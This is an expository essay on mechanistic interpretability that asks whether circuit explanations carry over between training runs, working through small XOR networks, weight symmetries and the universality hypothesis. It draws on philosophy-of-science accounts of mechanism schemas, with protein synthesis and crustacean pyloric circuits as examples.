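# What Mechanistic Interpretability Can Explain Across Training Runs: Mechanism Schemas in Neural Networks

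## Training runs, circuits and the question of what recurs

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers choose an architecture (the network's structure), training data and a training procedure, which automatically adjusts the values until the outputs are good. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. After training, researchers investigate what the model learned, usually by studying a single network.

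Suppose a laboratory trains the same architecture twice on the same data and changes only the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting values. The two networks will usually score about equally well, but a component that does some job in the first may have no counterpart in the second. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that share an architecture and a dataset end up with the same internal parts. If they do not, an explanation that took months to work out may be true of only one network. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a researcher might mistake a structure produced by accident in one training run for a clue to the disease.

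A single explanation might cover two networks with different parts if it is abstract enough. Philosophers of science call such an explanation a mechanism schema. It describes roles and how they fit together without specifying which parts fill them. Whether such schemas hold across training runs depends first on what the parts of a network are and which differences between two networks matter.

### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

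A neuron, or unit, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit with incoming weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when only one of them is. Training changes the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

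Most current language models are transformers, which have a slightly different anatomy. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its own output back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

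$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list of numbers that represents the token before any processing. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block of ordinary neurons in layer $k$, and $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the positions it can read, then writes a transformed mixture of their contents into the stream. Because these outputs are added together, a researcher can examine what any single head or block contributed to the total.

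Features and circuits are parts of an explanation of a network, not parts of its architecture like neurons and heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the circuits programme in image models, defines a feature as a function of the input that yields a single number, such as how strongly a curve is present at some spot in a picture. It identifies features in the network with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest direction, but it often makes a poor feature. One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier the essay studies most closely, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a network does not divide naturally into neurons, heads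 or whole layers.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In later work on language models, the nodes of a circuit may also be whole attention heads or MLP blocks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, describes a usage in which a circuit is a group of components that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. As an example of a mechanistic explanation, the paper explains how a language model can continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it.

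### Ablation and patching

A neuron that fires whenever a picture contains a curve may still have no effect on the network's output. Researchers can test for an effect by ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. A large drop in performance is evidence that the behaviour depended on the component. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) also use ablation to test their explanation of a network. If it is right, removing the parts included in the explanation should ruin performance, while removing the parts treated as noise should not reduce it.

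Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried information about which country the sentence named.

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" requires causal evidence of this sort, though many researchers now apply the word to any inspection of a model's internals.

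### Differences that change nothing

Some of the differences between two trained networks are empty, and a very small network is enough to show it. The task of exclusive or (XOR) is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can do it. Let network A have these hand-picked values:

- unit 1: incoming weights 1 and 1, bias 0, outgoing weight 1
- unit 2: incoming weights 1 and 1, bias −1, outgoing weight −2

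The output is then

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

On the input (1, 1), the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as it should be.

Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the output adds the same two terms. We can also double everything that enters unit 2 (weights 2 and 2, bias −2) and halve its outgoing weight to −1. On (1, 1), the activation of unit 2 rises from 1 to 2, and the output is still 2 − 2 = 0. The output stays the same for every input, because ReLU(2z) is always twice ReLU(z). Comparing the original and changed networks weight by weight or activation by activation would show a difference, even though they compute exactly the same function.

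Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give the general form of both symmetries. Reordering the units of a hidden layer works with any nonlinear function, and a layer of $d$ units has $d!$ orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units. Rescaling requires a function $\sigma$ with $\sigma(ct) = c\,\sigma(t)$ for every positive $c$, which is true of the ReLU but not of the sigmoid or tanh. With such a function, each hidden unit can be rescaled independently by any positive factor, so the equivalent networks form a continuous family. Deng and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU networks, no other sufficiently regular transformation of the whole weight space preserves the network's function.

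Particular settings of the weights can have more symmetries than these, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways the extra ones arise. In a simple case of redundancy, a third unit added to network A with an outgoing weight of zero would respond to inputs but contribute nothing to the output. A unit can also be replaced by two copies that split its outgoing weight. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by undoing those steps.

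Transformers have the reordering symmetry too. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a head's number is arbitrary, and head 7 in one training run may match head 2 in another. A search for counterparts therefore cannot go by position, and the raw distance between two sets of weights is a bad guide to how different the networks are. As *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* notes, networks trained from different starting points lie far apart in weight space while expressing similar functions, and some work suggests that they may be close together after accounting for reordering.

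Other differences are real. Let network B also solve XOR, but by

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

One of its units is active when the first input is larger, and the other is active when the second input is larger. The two networks compare as follows.

| Input | A: unit 1, unit 2 | A: output | B: unit 1, unit 2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
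| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A and B agree on all four cases of the task but differ at (½, ½), which is not one of them. Swapping or rescaling cannot turn one into the other, since those operations leave the output unchanged at every input. Such pairs also arise in training, without hand-picked weights. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions. More subtly, two deeper networks can agree on every input but reach their answers through different intermediate steps, much as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods.

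### The universality hypothesis

Setting aside the empty differences, how much of what remains recurs from one network to the next? Olah and colleagues gave the optimistic answer in 2020, as the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this universality and noted that others had proposed similar ideas earlier. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that they had seen detectors for curves and a few other low-level features in several image classifiers.

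They also wrote that better evidence would require characterising several features carefully, showing that the same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation between two neurons in two networks is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies are different features but will fire on many of the same pictures. If the hypothesis were true in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

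Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that such models share common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Barez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, with the weak form concerning shared algorithms or recurring computational patterns and the strong form concerning internal representations.

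If the strong form held, a circuit found in one network would also describe the next, apart from relabelling. Under the weak form, a researcher studying a new network knows what kind of mechanism to look for but still has to find it.

The weak form can be too easy to satisfy. Networks A and B share the principle of thresholding weighted sums of their inputs and then combining the results, but so does every two-unit ReLU network, whatever its task. Saying that both compute XOR only restates the behaviour to be explained. Weak universality is therefore informative only when the shared description is specific enough to exclude some networks that do the task equally well. The description "one unit detects that the inputs total more than 1, and its output cancels the other's" would qualify because it is true of A, remains true when the units are swapped or rescaled, and is false of B.

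### Robust to what?

Researchers often call an explanation robust without saying what they varied. At least three things can vary, and the small XOR networks are enough to distinguish them.

In the cleanest comparison between training runs, the researcher changes only the seed. Bali and colleagues call the resulting networks refits. Olah and colleagues make a broader claim that also covers different architectures and training data. An explanation that holds across seeds can still fail when the architecture changes, so it matters how much of the training setup and architecture stayed the same.

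The inputs can also vary while the network stays the same. Someone who studied A only on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would find unit 2 inactive and conclude that unit 1 alone was the circuit. But on (1, 1), that circuit outputs 2 instead of the correct answer, 0. The same risk exists in larger models because of how researchers define circuits. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of work. One specifies a capability by a dataset of queries and counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The other traces the computation behind a single query. In both cases, the explanation depends on the chosen inputs, and different inputs may yield a different circuit from the same weights.

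Lastly, the method of discovery can change which units appear to matter, even when the network and input stay the same. On the input (1, 0), network A outputs 1 and unit 2 has an activation of zero. Ablating unit 2 by setting its activation to zero therefore changes nothing, and the unit appears irrelevant. Setting the activation instead to its average over the four XOR cases, which is ¼, lowers the output to ½, and the unit appears to matter. Barez and colleagues make the general point that different interpretability methods rest on different assumptions and produce different types of explanation.

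An explanation can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. Describing unit 2 as the part that cancels when the inputs total more than 1 is correct for A on every input, whichever ablation is chosen. But if a second training run ended in B, the network would have no such unit.

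## Mechanism schemas in the philosophy of science

Calling unit 2 of network A "the part that cancels" identifies it by its job rather than by its number or weights. Biologists describe molecules and cells in the same way, and philosophers of science have studied what such descriptions contain and when they explain anything. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave an often-cited account based on neurobiology and molecular biology. They suspected that it would fit many other sciences but left the question open. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, has since applied the mechanist approach to deep networks, treating neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns as candidate parts.

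Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce some change in a regular way. Entities are the parts, such as a neurotransmitter molecule and the receptor it fits, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding, bending, opening and diffusing. Machamer and colleagues object that earlier philosophers, who tended to speak of parts and their interactions or of a system passing from one state to the next, left out how one stage brings about another. Organisation includes the location, shape and orientation of the parts, and the order, rate and duration of their activities. A mechanism is regular if it works in the same way under the same conditions, at least for the most part.

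The description of a mechanism begins with set-up conditions and ends with termination conditions. One example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. When the cell is at rest, the inside is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The set-up conditions include the channel's place in the membrane, the different concentrations of sodium on the two sides, and a row of positive charges along a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the protein. A change in voltage spreads along the membrane and repels those charges. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, the protein bends, and hairpin-shaped pieces move into the pore, where their charges make the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow into the cell, and the inside becomes less negative and finally positive. The termination condition is this rise in sodium and voltage.

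Machamer and colleagues avoid calling these conditions inputs and outputs because some of them, such as the shape of the protein and its place in the membrane, are part of the mechanism and do not enter it from outside. Likewise, the set-up conditions in a trained network include the trained weights and the wiring as well as the text or image that a user supplies.

Parts usually contain smaller mechanisms, so every description of a mechanism has to stop at some level. Molecular biologists generally stop at molecules and ions rather than continuing down to quantum physics. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and hold that the stopping point depends on the field and its researchers' interests. Molecular biologists agree on where to stop, but researchers still dispute whether a neural network has parts that could serve as a stopping point.

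### From DNA to protein

Scientists usually want an account of a type of mechanism rather than every detail of one mechanism in one cell. Machamer and colleagues introduce the term "mechanism schema" for a shortened, abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. Their main example is a diagram James Watson published in 1965, which in its simplest form is DNA → RNA → protein. Each arrow stands for a set of activities. The first arrow is transcription, in which the cell makes an RNA copy of a stretch of DNA. The second is translation, in which the cell builds a protein whose amino acids follow the order of the bases in the RNA.

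A fuller version of the schema has five roles.

| Role | Activity | What differs from one protein to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Coding stretch of DNA | Sets the order of bases in the RNA | The sequence of bases |
| Messenger RNA | Carries a linear copy of that order to the ribosome | The complementary sequence |
| Transfer RNAs | Bring amino acids and form hydrogen bonds with the messenger | Which ones bond, and in what order |
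| Ribosome | Holds the RNAs together so that neighbouring amino acids can join | Nothing tied to the particular protein |
| Amino acids | Form strong covalent bonds with their neighbours | Their number and order |

We instantiate the schema by putting particular things in these roles. Suppose the cell reads a stretch of DNA as TAC AAA. The complementary messenger RNA is AUG UUU, because A pairs with U (RNA's counterpart of T), T with A, and C with G. The genetic code assigns AUG to the amino acid methionine and UUU to phenylalanine, so the protein will have those two side by side. If the last DNA base were T instead of A, the second triplet would be UUA, which stands for leucine. The roles and their order would be the same, with different fillers, and the schema would explain why one protein has leucine where the other has phenylalanine.

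Instantiation comes in degrees. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, points out that researchers can specify a schema piece by piece, long before they describe one particular mechanism. A schema can also be instantiated in unexpected material. Machamer and colleagues imagine a biologist who writes an algorithm that relates DNA bases, RNA bases and amino acids as the schema does. Once the algorithm runs on a computer, it is an actual mechanism, but of a very different kind, with no hydrogen bonds. Two systems can therefore fit the same three-word schema and share almost none of their activities.

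### Abstraction, gaps and scope

A description of a mechanism can leave out a detail because nobody needs it, which makes the description abstract, or because nobody knows it, which leaves a gap. Machamer and colleagues reserve the word "sketch" for a description with gaps, where one stage is supposed to lead to the next but nobody yet knows which part or activity connects them. *The Product Guides the Process* (Darden, Pal and colleagues, 2017) treats abstraction and incompleteness as separate scales, one running from abstract to specific and the other from sketchy to sufficiently complete. It also distinguishes black boxes, where the component is unknown, from grey boxes, where researchers know the function but not what carries it out.

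The history of protein synthesis has examples at many points on these two scales. According to Darden, Watson drew a mechanism in 1952 that began with DNA, went through some unknown stage involving RNA and ended in protein, which made it a sketch. By about 1970 biologists had worked out the details, and DNA → RNA → protein was a schema that anyone could fill in as needed, though the arrows looked much the same as in 1952. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram had more detail than Watson's, including the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids and the site in the cell where proteins form. But no activity in it could put the amino acids in order, and more detail about energy would not have fixed this. Machamer and colleagues therefore class it as an incomplete sketch.

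A description of a mechanism can also have no obvious gaps and still be false. In 1954 Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it, and that neighbouring amino acids then bonded. The proposal described parts and activities that could produce an ordered protein. But biologists soon found that DNA sequences differ greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, hardly differs. Such uniform RNA was unlikely to have the variety of holes that the proposal needed. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct. An intelligible account of a circuit in a neural network may likewise be wrong, so it has to be tested.

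A schema's scope, the range of systems in which it holds, is also distinct from its degree of abstraction. In some RNA viruses, the schema for protein synthesis is just RNA → protein. In retroviruses, which copy their RNA back into DNA, it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. Machamer and colleagues observe that both schemas are as abstract as Watson's diagram but hold in far fewer cases. So a researcher who removes detail from an explanation of one network cannot assume that the resulting schema will hold in another.

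### Using a schema to find a mechanism

Darden treats schemas as tools of discovery as well as explanation. In what she calls schema instantiation, a researcher trying to explain a phenomenon chooses an abstract schema of a promising type, then looks for entities and activities that could fill its roles. Any unfilled role shows where work remains. In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver find that molecular biologists and biochemists used this strategy in the 1950s and 1960s as they approached the same mechanism from different sides.

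Selection is one of her examples. In the abstract schema, a process produces variants, an interaction with the environment poses a challenge to them, and some variants benefit more than others. Adding details to this schema can give natural selection, and further detail accounts for the stout beaks of Galápagos finches that had to crack hard seeds in a drought. Different details give immunology's clonal selection theory of antibody production. Researchers can build such a schema by comparing analogous theories and dropping the details on which they differ. They can also start from the roles they expect the parts to play, as Watson did in 1952.

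A borrowed schema can mislead, as it did when biochemists studied protein synthesis. They used a schema that had worked for other synthesis reactions, in which reactants take up energy, form high-energy intermediates and recombine into the product with the help of enzymes. They correctly found a high-energy intermediate, but it was unexpectedly attached to RNA. Their schema had no role for RNA, because nucleic acids are neither reactants nor products in the reaction. Nucleic acids order the amino acids, and Darden notes that biologists had to devise a second schema for this ordering and add it to the first. The biochemists reasoned backwards from the finished protein while the molecular biologists reasoned forwards from DNA, and their work met at the intermediate steps.

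Darden presents these strategies as advice drawn from hindsight and does not promise that they will always work. A schema recovered from one network could likewise guide the search in a second network. The RNA episode is a reason to keep looking for activities that the schema omits, even after researchers have filled every role in it.

### How much detail an explanation needs

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a schema can leave out and still explain. The debate centres on the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, which Kaplan and Craver (2011) proposed for mathematical models of the brain in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. 3M requires the variables in a model to correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations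 between the components.

The requirement excludes what mechanists call phenomenal models, which describe a mechanism's inputs, modulators and outputs but not its internal causal structure. A familiar example is the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) uses the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, to show that whether a model is phenomenal can depend on the question. Suppose Anna's balloon pops while she heats it with a hair dryer. The law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the volume of the gas to its temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the expansion in exact terms. Similarly, the fact that network A computes XOR may explain why a program that relies on A behaved as it did, but it doesn't explain how A computes XOR.

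Critics took 3M to imply that every added detail improves an explanation. Siegel and Craver reply that a model need only reveal some details of the mechanism, and that the requirement separates models that do so from those that only describe the phenomenon to be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports correspondence in which Craver rejects the "more details the better" reading. He points out that a complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use. Under 3M, a model is too abstract only when nothing in it maps onto anything inside the system.

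That standard is easy to meet, and in later work Craver and Kaplan said more about which details count. On their view, an explanation should tell us why the system did one thing rather than another. A detail is relevant if it makes a difference to that contrast, and an explanation is too abstract if it omits relevant details. Suppose we ask why network A outputs 0 rather than 2 on the input (1, 1). The threshold of unit 2 is relevant, and so is how strongly that unit counts against the other. Doubling everything that enters unit 2 and halving what leaves it is irrelevant. If we asked instead why unit 2 has an activation of 1 rather than 2, the scale of its weights would be the relevant detail.

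Levy and Bechtel's *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013) defends explanations that go further and leave out the identity of the parts. Sometimes the pattern of causal connections explains a system's behavior, and a graph of nodes and arrows is enough to work out how any system with that pattern will behave. Their example is network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in gene regulation. In one common motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Because Y takes time to build up, Z switches on after a long pulse of X but not a brief one, whichever genes are involved. Such an explanation is too abstract if it omits the pattern of connections or anything else the result depends on, such as the delay in Y.

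Boone and Piccinini reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) by arguing that the phenomena scientists explain are usually general. A biologist wants to know how sodium channels open, rather than what is peculiar to one channel on one occasion. Scientists use abstraction to identify the components, causal powers and relations that produce the general phenomenon, so even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation will include it. They could not accept a description as mechanistic if it were so abstract that it no longer identified any components, causal powers or relations.

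Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, rejects the assumption that all explanations in neuroscience must be mechanistic. She analyses a mathematical model that, in her view, is explanatory but cannot be accommodated by the mechanist framework. She classes it as a minimal model explanation, a notion from the philosopher Robert Batterman, which explains why different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't affect the behaviour. If she is right, someone could explain why two training runs end in the same behaviour without naming any part of either network. A mechanism schema addresses a different question, which is how each network produces that behaviour.

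Two further proposals deal with artificial neural networks directly, though as models of the brain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++. First, the model must be "runnable", meaning that it keeps enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon when someone runs it. Second, the model must map onto a brain by the same principles that map one brain onto another. Cao and Yamins call such a mapping a similarity transform. Neuroscientists already need ways to compare recordings across animals, because brains differ from one animal to the next.

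Cao and Yamins base their argument on what neuroscientists already do. Experimenters studying vision mostly record how often neurons fire and ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. To a fair approximation, a visual neuron converts incoming firing rates into its own by the same kind of rule as a unit in an artificial network. Cao and Yamins call this approximation provisional, but they argue that anyone who rejects artificial networks because of it must also reject many standard analyses of brain data. They conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good abstract mechanistic models of the visual system.

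Runnability is a stricter test than 3M alone. A programmer cannot work out from "DNA → RNA → protein" which amino acid to add next, but can run the same schema once it includes the pairing rules and the genetic code. By this standard, a schema for a neural network would be too abstract if it named roles but gave no rule for what each part computes. The similarity transform also matters for training runs because it specifies in advance which differences between two individuals to disregard. If the transform allowed too much freedom, almost any two networks would match.

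Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, proposes that an abstract schema describes a generic mechanism, the real counterpart of an abstract type. A generic mechanism has the causal powers common to all the particular mechanisms that instantiate the type. One of her examples is lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress their neighbours. She argues that connectionist models, which are networks of simple neuron-like units, approximate generic mechanisms in the brain, so a model can be about something real without corresponding to any particular set of neurons. She rejects other philosophers' reading of the flow charts of cognitive psychology, which have boxes for steps such as filtering, as mechanism sketches awaiting detail. She argues that the charts do not specify entities and activities even sketchily, and that psychologists refine them without ever filling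 those in.

For networks from different training runs, the relevance standard is the most useful of these because it ties the amount of detail to a stated question. Darden, Pal and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. A team that wants to replace a faulty gene may need only a very abstract schema of how the gene leads to the disease, while a team designing a drug to act on the resulting protein may need the protein's three-dimensional structure.

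### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Philosophers speak of multiple realisation when different underlying parts produce the same function or organisation. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) describes a well-known biological case in the pyloric network, a small circuit of nerve cells that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire in a repeating cycle of bursts, one group after another in a fixed order.

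The team simulated the circuit as three model neurons with seven possible connections between them. They used five or six versions of each neuron, with different electrical properties, and five or six strengths for each connection. Combining these in every possible way produced 20,250,000 circuits. About a fifth of them produced a rhythm of the right general form. Roughly 450,000 (2 per cent) also stayed within the ranges measured in real lobsters for features such as cycle length and burst timing. Among these circuits, the strength of a given connection and the properties of a given neuron varied widely, though the rhythms could be almost indistinguishable.

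About 98 per cent of the combinations failed the stricter test, so the rhythm constrains the circuit, but not to a single set of values. The result came from simulations that all used the same neurons and possible connections, so the closest parallel is a set of artificial neural networks with the same architecture but different weights. The amount of variety to expect may depend on the task, because one hypothesis, the contravariance principle, holds that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions.

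Many of the successful circuits might fit one mechanism schema, in which a pacemaker neuron silences two others that then recover at different speeds. Their matching rhythms do not establish this, because two circuits could produce the same order of bursts while depending on different connections. If an experimenter cut, in both circuits, a connection that only one depends on, that circuit's rhythm would fail and the other's would continue.

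### Interventions on the parts

Machamer and colleagues write that "to explain is not merely to redescribe one regularity as a series of several." A schema of a mechanism differs from a series of named steps joined by arrows in that it implies what would happen if someone changed one part and left everything else, including the input, the same. Machamer and colleagues regard experiments of this kind as evidence for a schema. Siegel and Craver draw on the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which explanatory information answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

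Network A is small enough to check by hand. The schema has two roles. An adder sums the two inputs. A canceller is silent until the inputs total more than 1, and then subtracts twice the excess from the output. Two predictions follow:

- If a researcher holds the canceller at zero, the output on (1, 1) will rise from 0 to 2, and the other three cases of the task will not change.
- If a researcher runs the network on (1, 0) but gives the canceller the activation that it has on (1, 1), the output will fall from 1 to −1.

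Both predictions are true of A and of its rescaled version, but the interventions have to be defined by the unit's role. Fixing unit 2's activation at 1 on the input (1, 1) leaves the original network's output at 0 but makes the rescaled network output 1, because an activation of 1 no longer plays the same role there. Causal abstraction, a formal method for comparing a simple causal model with a network, depends on matching interventions by role.

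Network B fails both tests. Both of its units have zero activation on (1, 1), so holding either at zero changes nothing. Copying an activation from one run to another cannot push the network's output below zero, because neither unit's activation can be negative and both have positive output weights.

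## Whether neural networks divide into parts that a schema can name

Network A has only two units, and each does one job. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has about 300,000 neurons, and nobody assigned a job to any of them. To write a schema for such a network, researchers must first find parts that could fill the schema's roles, and such parts may not exist.

### Decomposition and localisation

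*Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes two strategies scientists use to find a system's parts. Decomposition breaks the system's activity into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a component. Someone studying network A might decompose XOR into adding the inputs and cancelling the excess, then localise the cancelling in unit 2. The same decomposition would fail in network B, because neither unit cancels anything. Bechtel and Richardson treat both strategies as fallible. Scientists start by assuming that a system divides, and when the assumption fails they learn how its parts depend on one another.

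The assumption is safest for systems that Herbert Simon called "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In such a system, the parts within each component interact strongly, but the components interact only weakly with one another. Simon's example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If some spots start warmer than others, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. We can therefore study one room over a short period while ignoring the others, and over a longer period we need to know only the other rooms' average temperatures.

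For two rooms, we can write the strength of every influence between cubicles as a matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} M_1 & 0 \\ 0 & M_2 \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon C$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ contain the influences within each room, $C$ contains those between the rooms, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the rooms would be two separate systems. As $\varepsilon$ grows, predictions based on one room alone get worse.

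A transformer's architecture does little to isolate its parts from one another. Each attention head or MLP block can read whatever earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so any weak coupling between parts has to come from the trained weights. The coupling may also depend on the task. Two heads might have little effect on each other when the model continues a repeated sequence but interact strongly when it does arithmetic. A schema for one behaviour needs only the parts relevant to that behaviour to be nearly decomposable.

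### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, using discovery strategies from the life sciences such as decomposition, localisation and experimental manipulation. They contrast these strategies with tools that explain a single decision, for example by highlighting the parts of an input that influenced it. Such tools are useful, but they do not explain how the whole system works or how it will behave in new situations.

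One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made others like it predictable. This is good evidence that localisation can work for one behaviour. But Kästner and Crook want an account of a model's entire functional organisation, and finding a few such neurons only weakly supports the idea that the rest of CLIP divides as neatly.

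Rabiza adds a third step, recomposition, to decomposition and localisation. After taking a system apart, a researcher has to show how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. Without this step, the researcher could mistake a list of neurons with plausible labels for an explanation.

Both accounts allow parts other than neurons. Kästner and Crook count any structure that serves a function, including a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further, holding that the relevant variables are generally not neurons. They think researchers have to posit features and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

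Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist inside it), causal-mechanistic (tracing the causal steps from input to output) and falsifiable (making claims that a test could refute). They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the model's activations at each layer. On the four XOR cases, the formula for network B is behaviourally faithful to network A but not explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate values differ from A's.

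Explanatory faithfulness is a hard standard for a schema to meet when it covers several training runs. For example, no single list of intermediate values matches both network A and its rescaled version. A schema for both has to leave the scale unspecified and include a rule for translating "the canceller is active" into each network's numbers.

The definition also does not guarantee that such explanations exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if the conjecture were false.

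### The objection from complexity

Several authors have argued that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition, so mechanistic explanations cannot make them understandable. Stein, in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, argues that neural networks seem to have that kind of structure, so either they are simpler than they seem or mechanistic interpretability does not provide genuine mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that empirical evidence counts against the first option, and uses case studies of central examples in the field to support the second.

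A defender of schemas might reject the choice as posed, because near-decomposability comes in degrees and a network might divide well for one behaviour and badly for another.

The case studies are harder to answer in this way, because a circuit diagram with arrows that nobody can explain is a sketch, and removing detail from it does not make it a schema.

The strength of the objection depends on the scale at which decomposition fails. A mechanism schema cannot describe a network that has no separable parts of any size, but if only the neurons are inseparable, a schema can still assign roles to attention heads, groups of neurons or directions.

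Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also appeal to complexity in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can compress a very large model into an explanation that a person could grasp, and they recommend starting from high-level representations spread across many neurons. Their doubt applies most clearly to the complete account of a model that Kästner and Crook hope for. A schema of one behaviour deliberately leaves out detail, and the representations that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer could fill its roles. Researchers would still have to explain how the network produces each representation and what later layers do with it.

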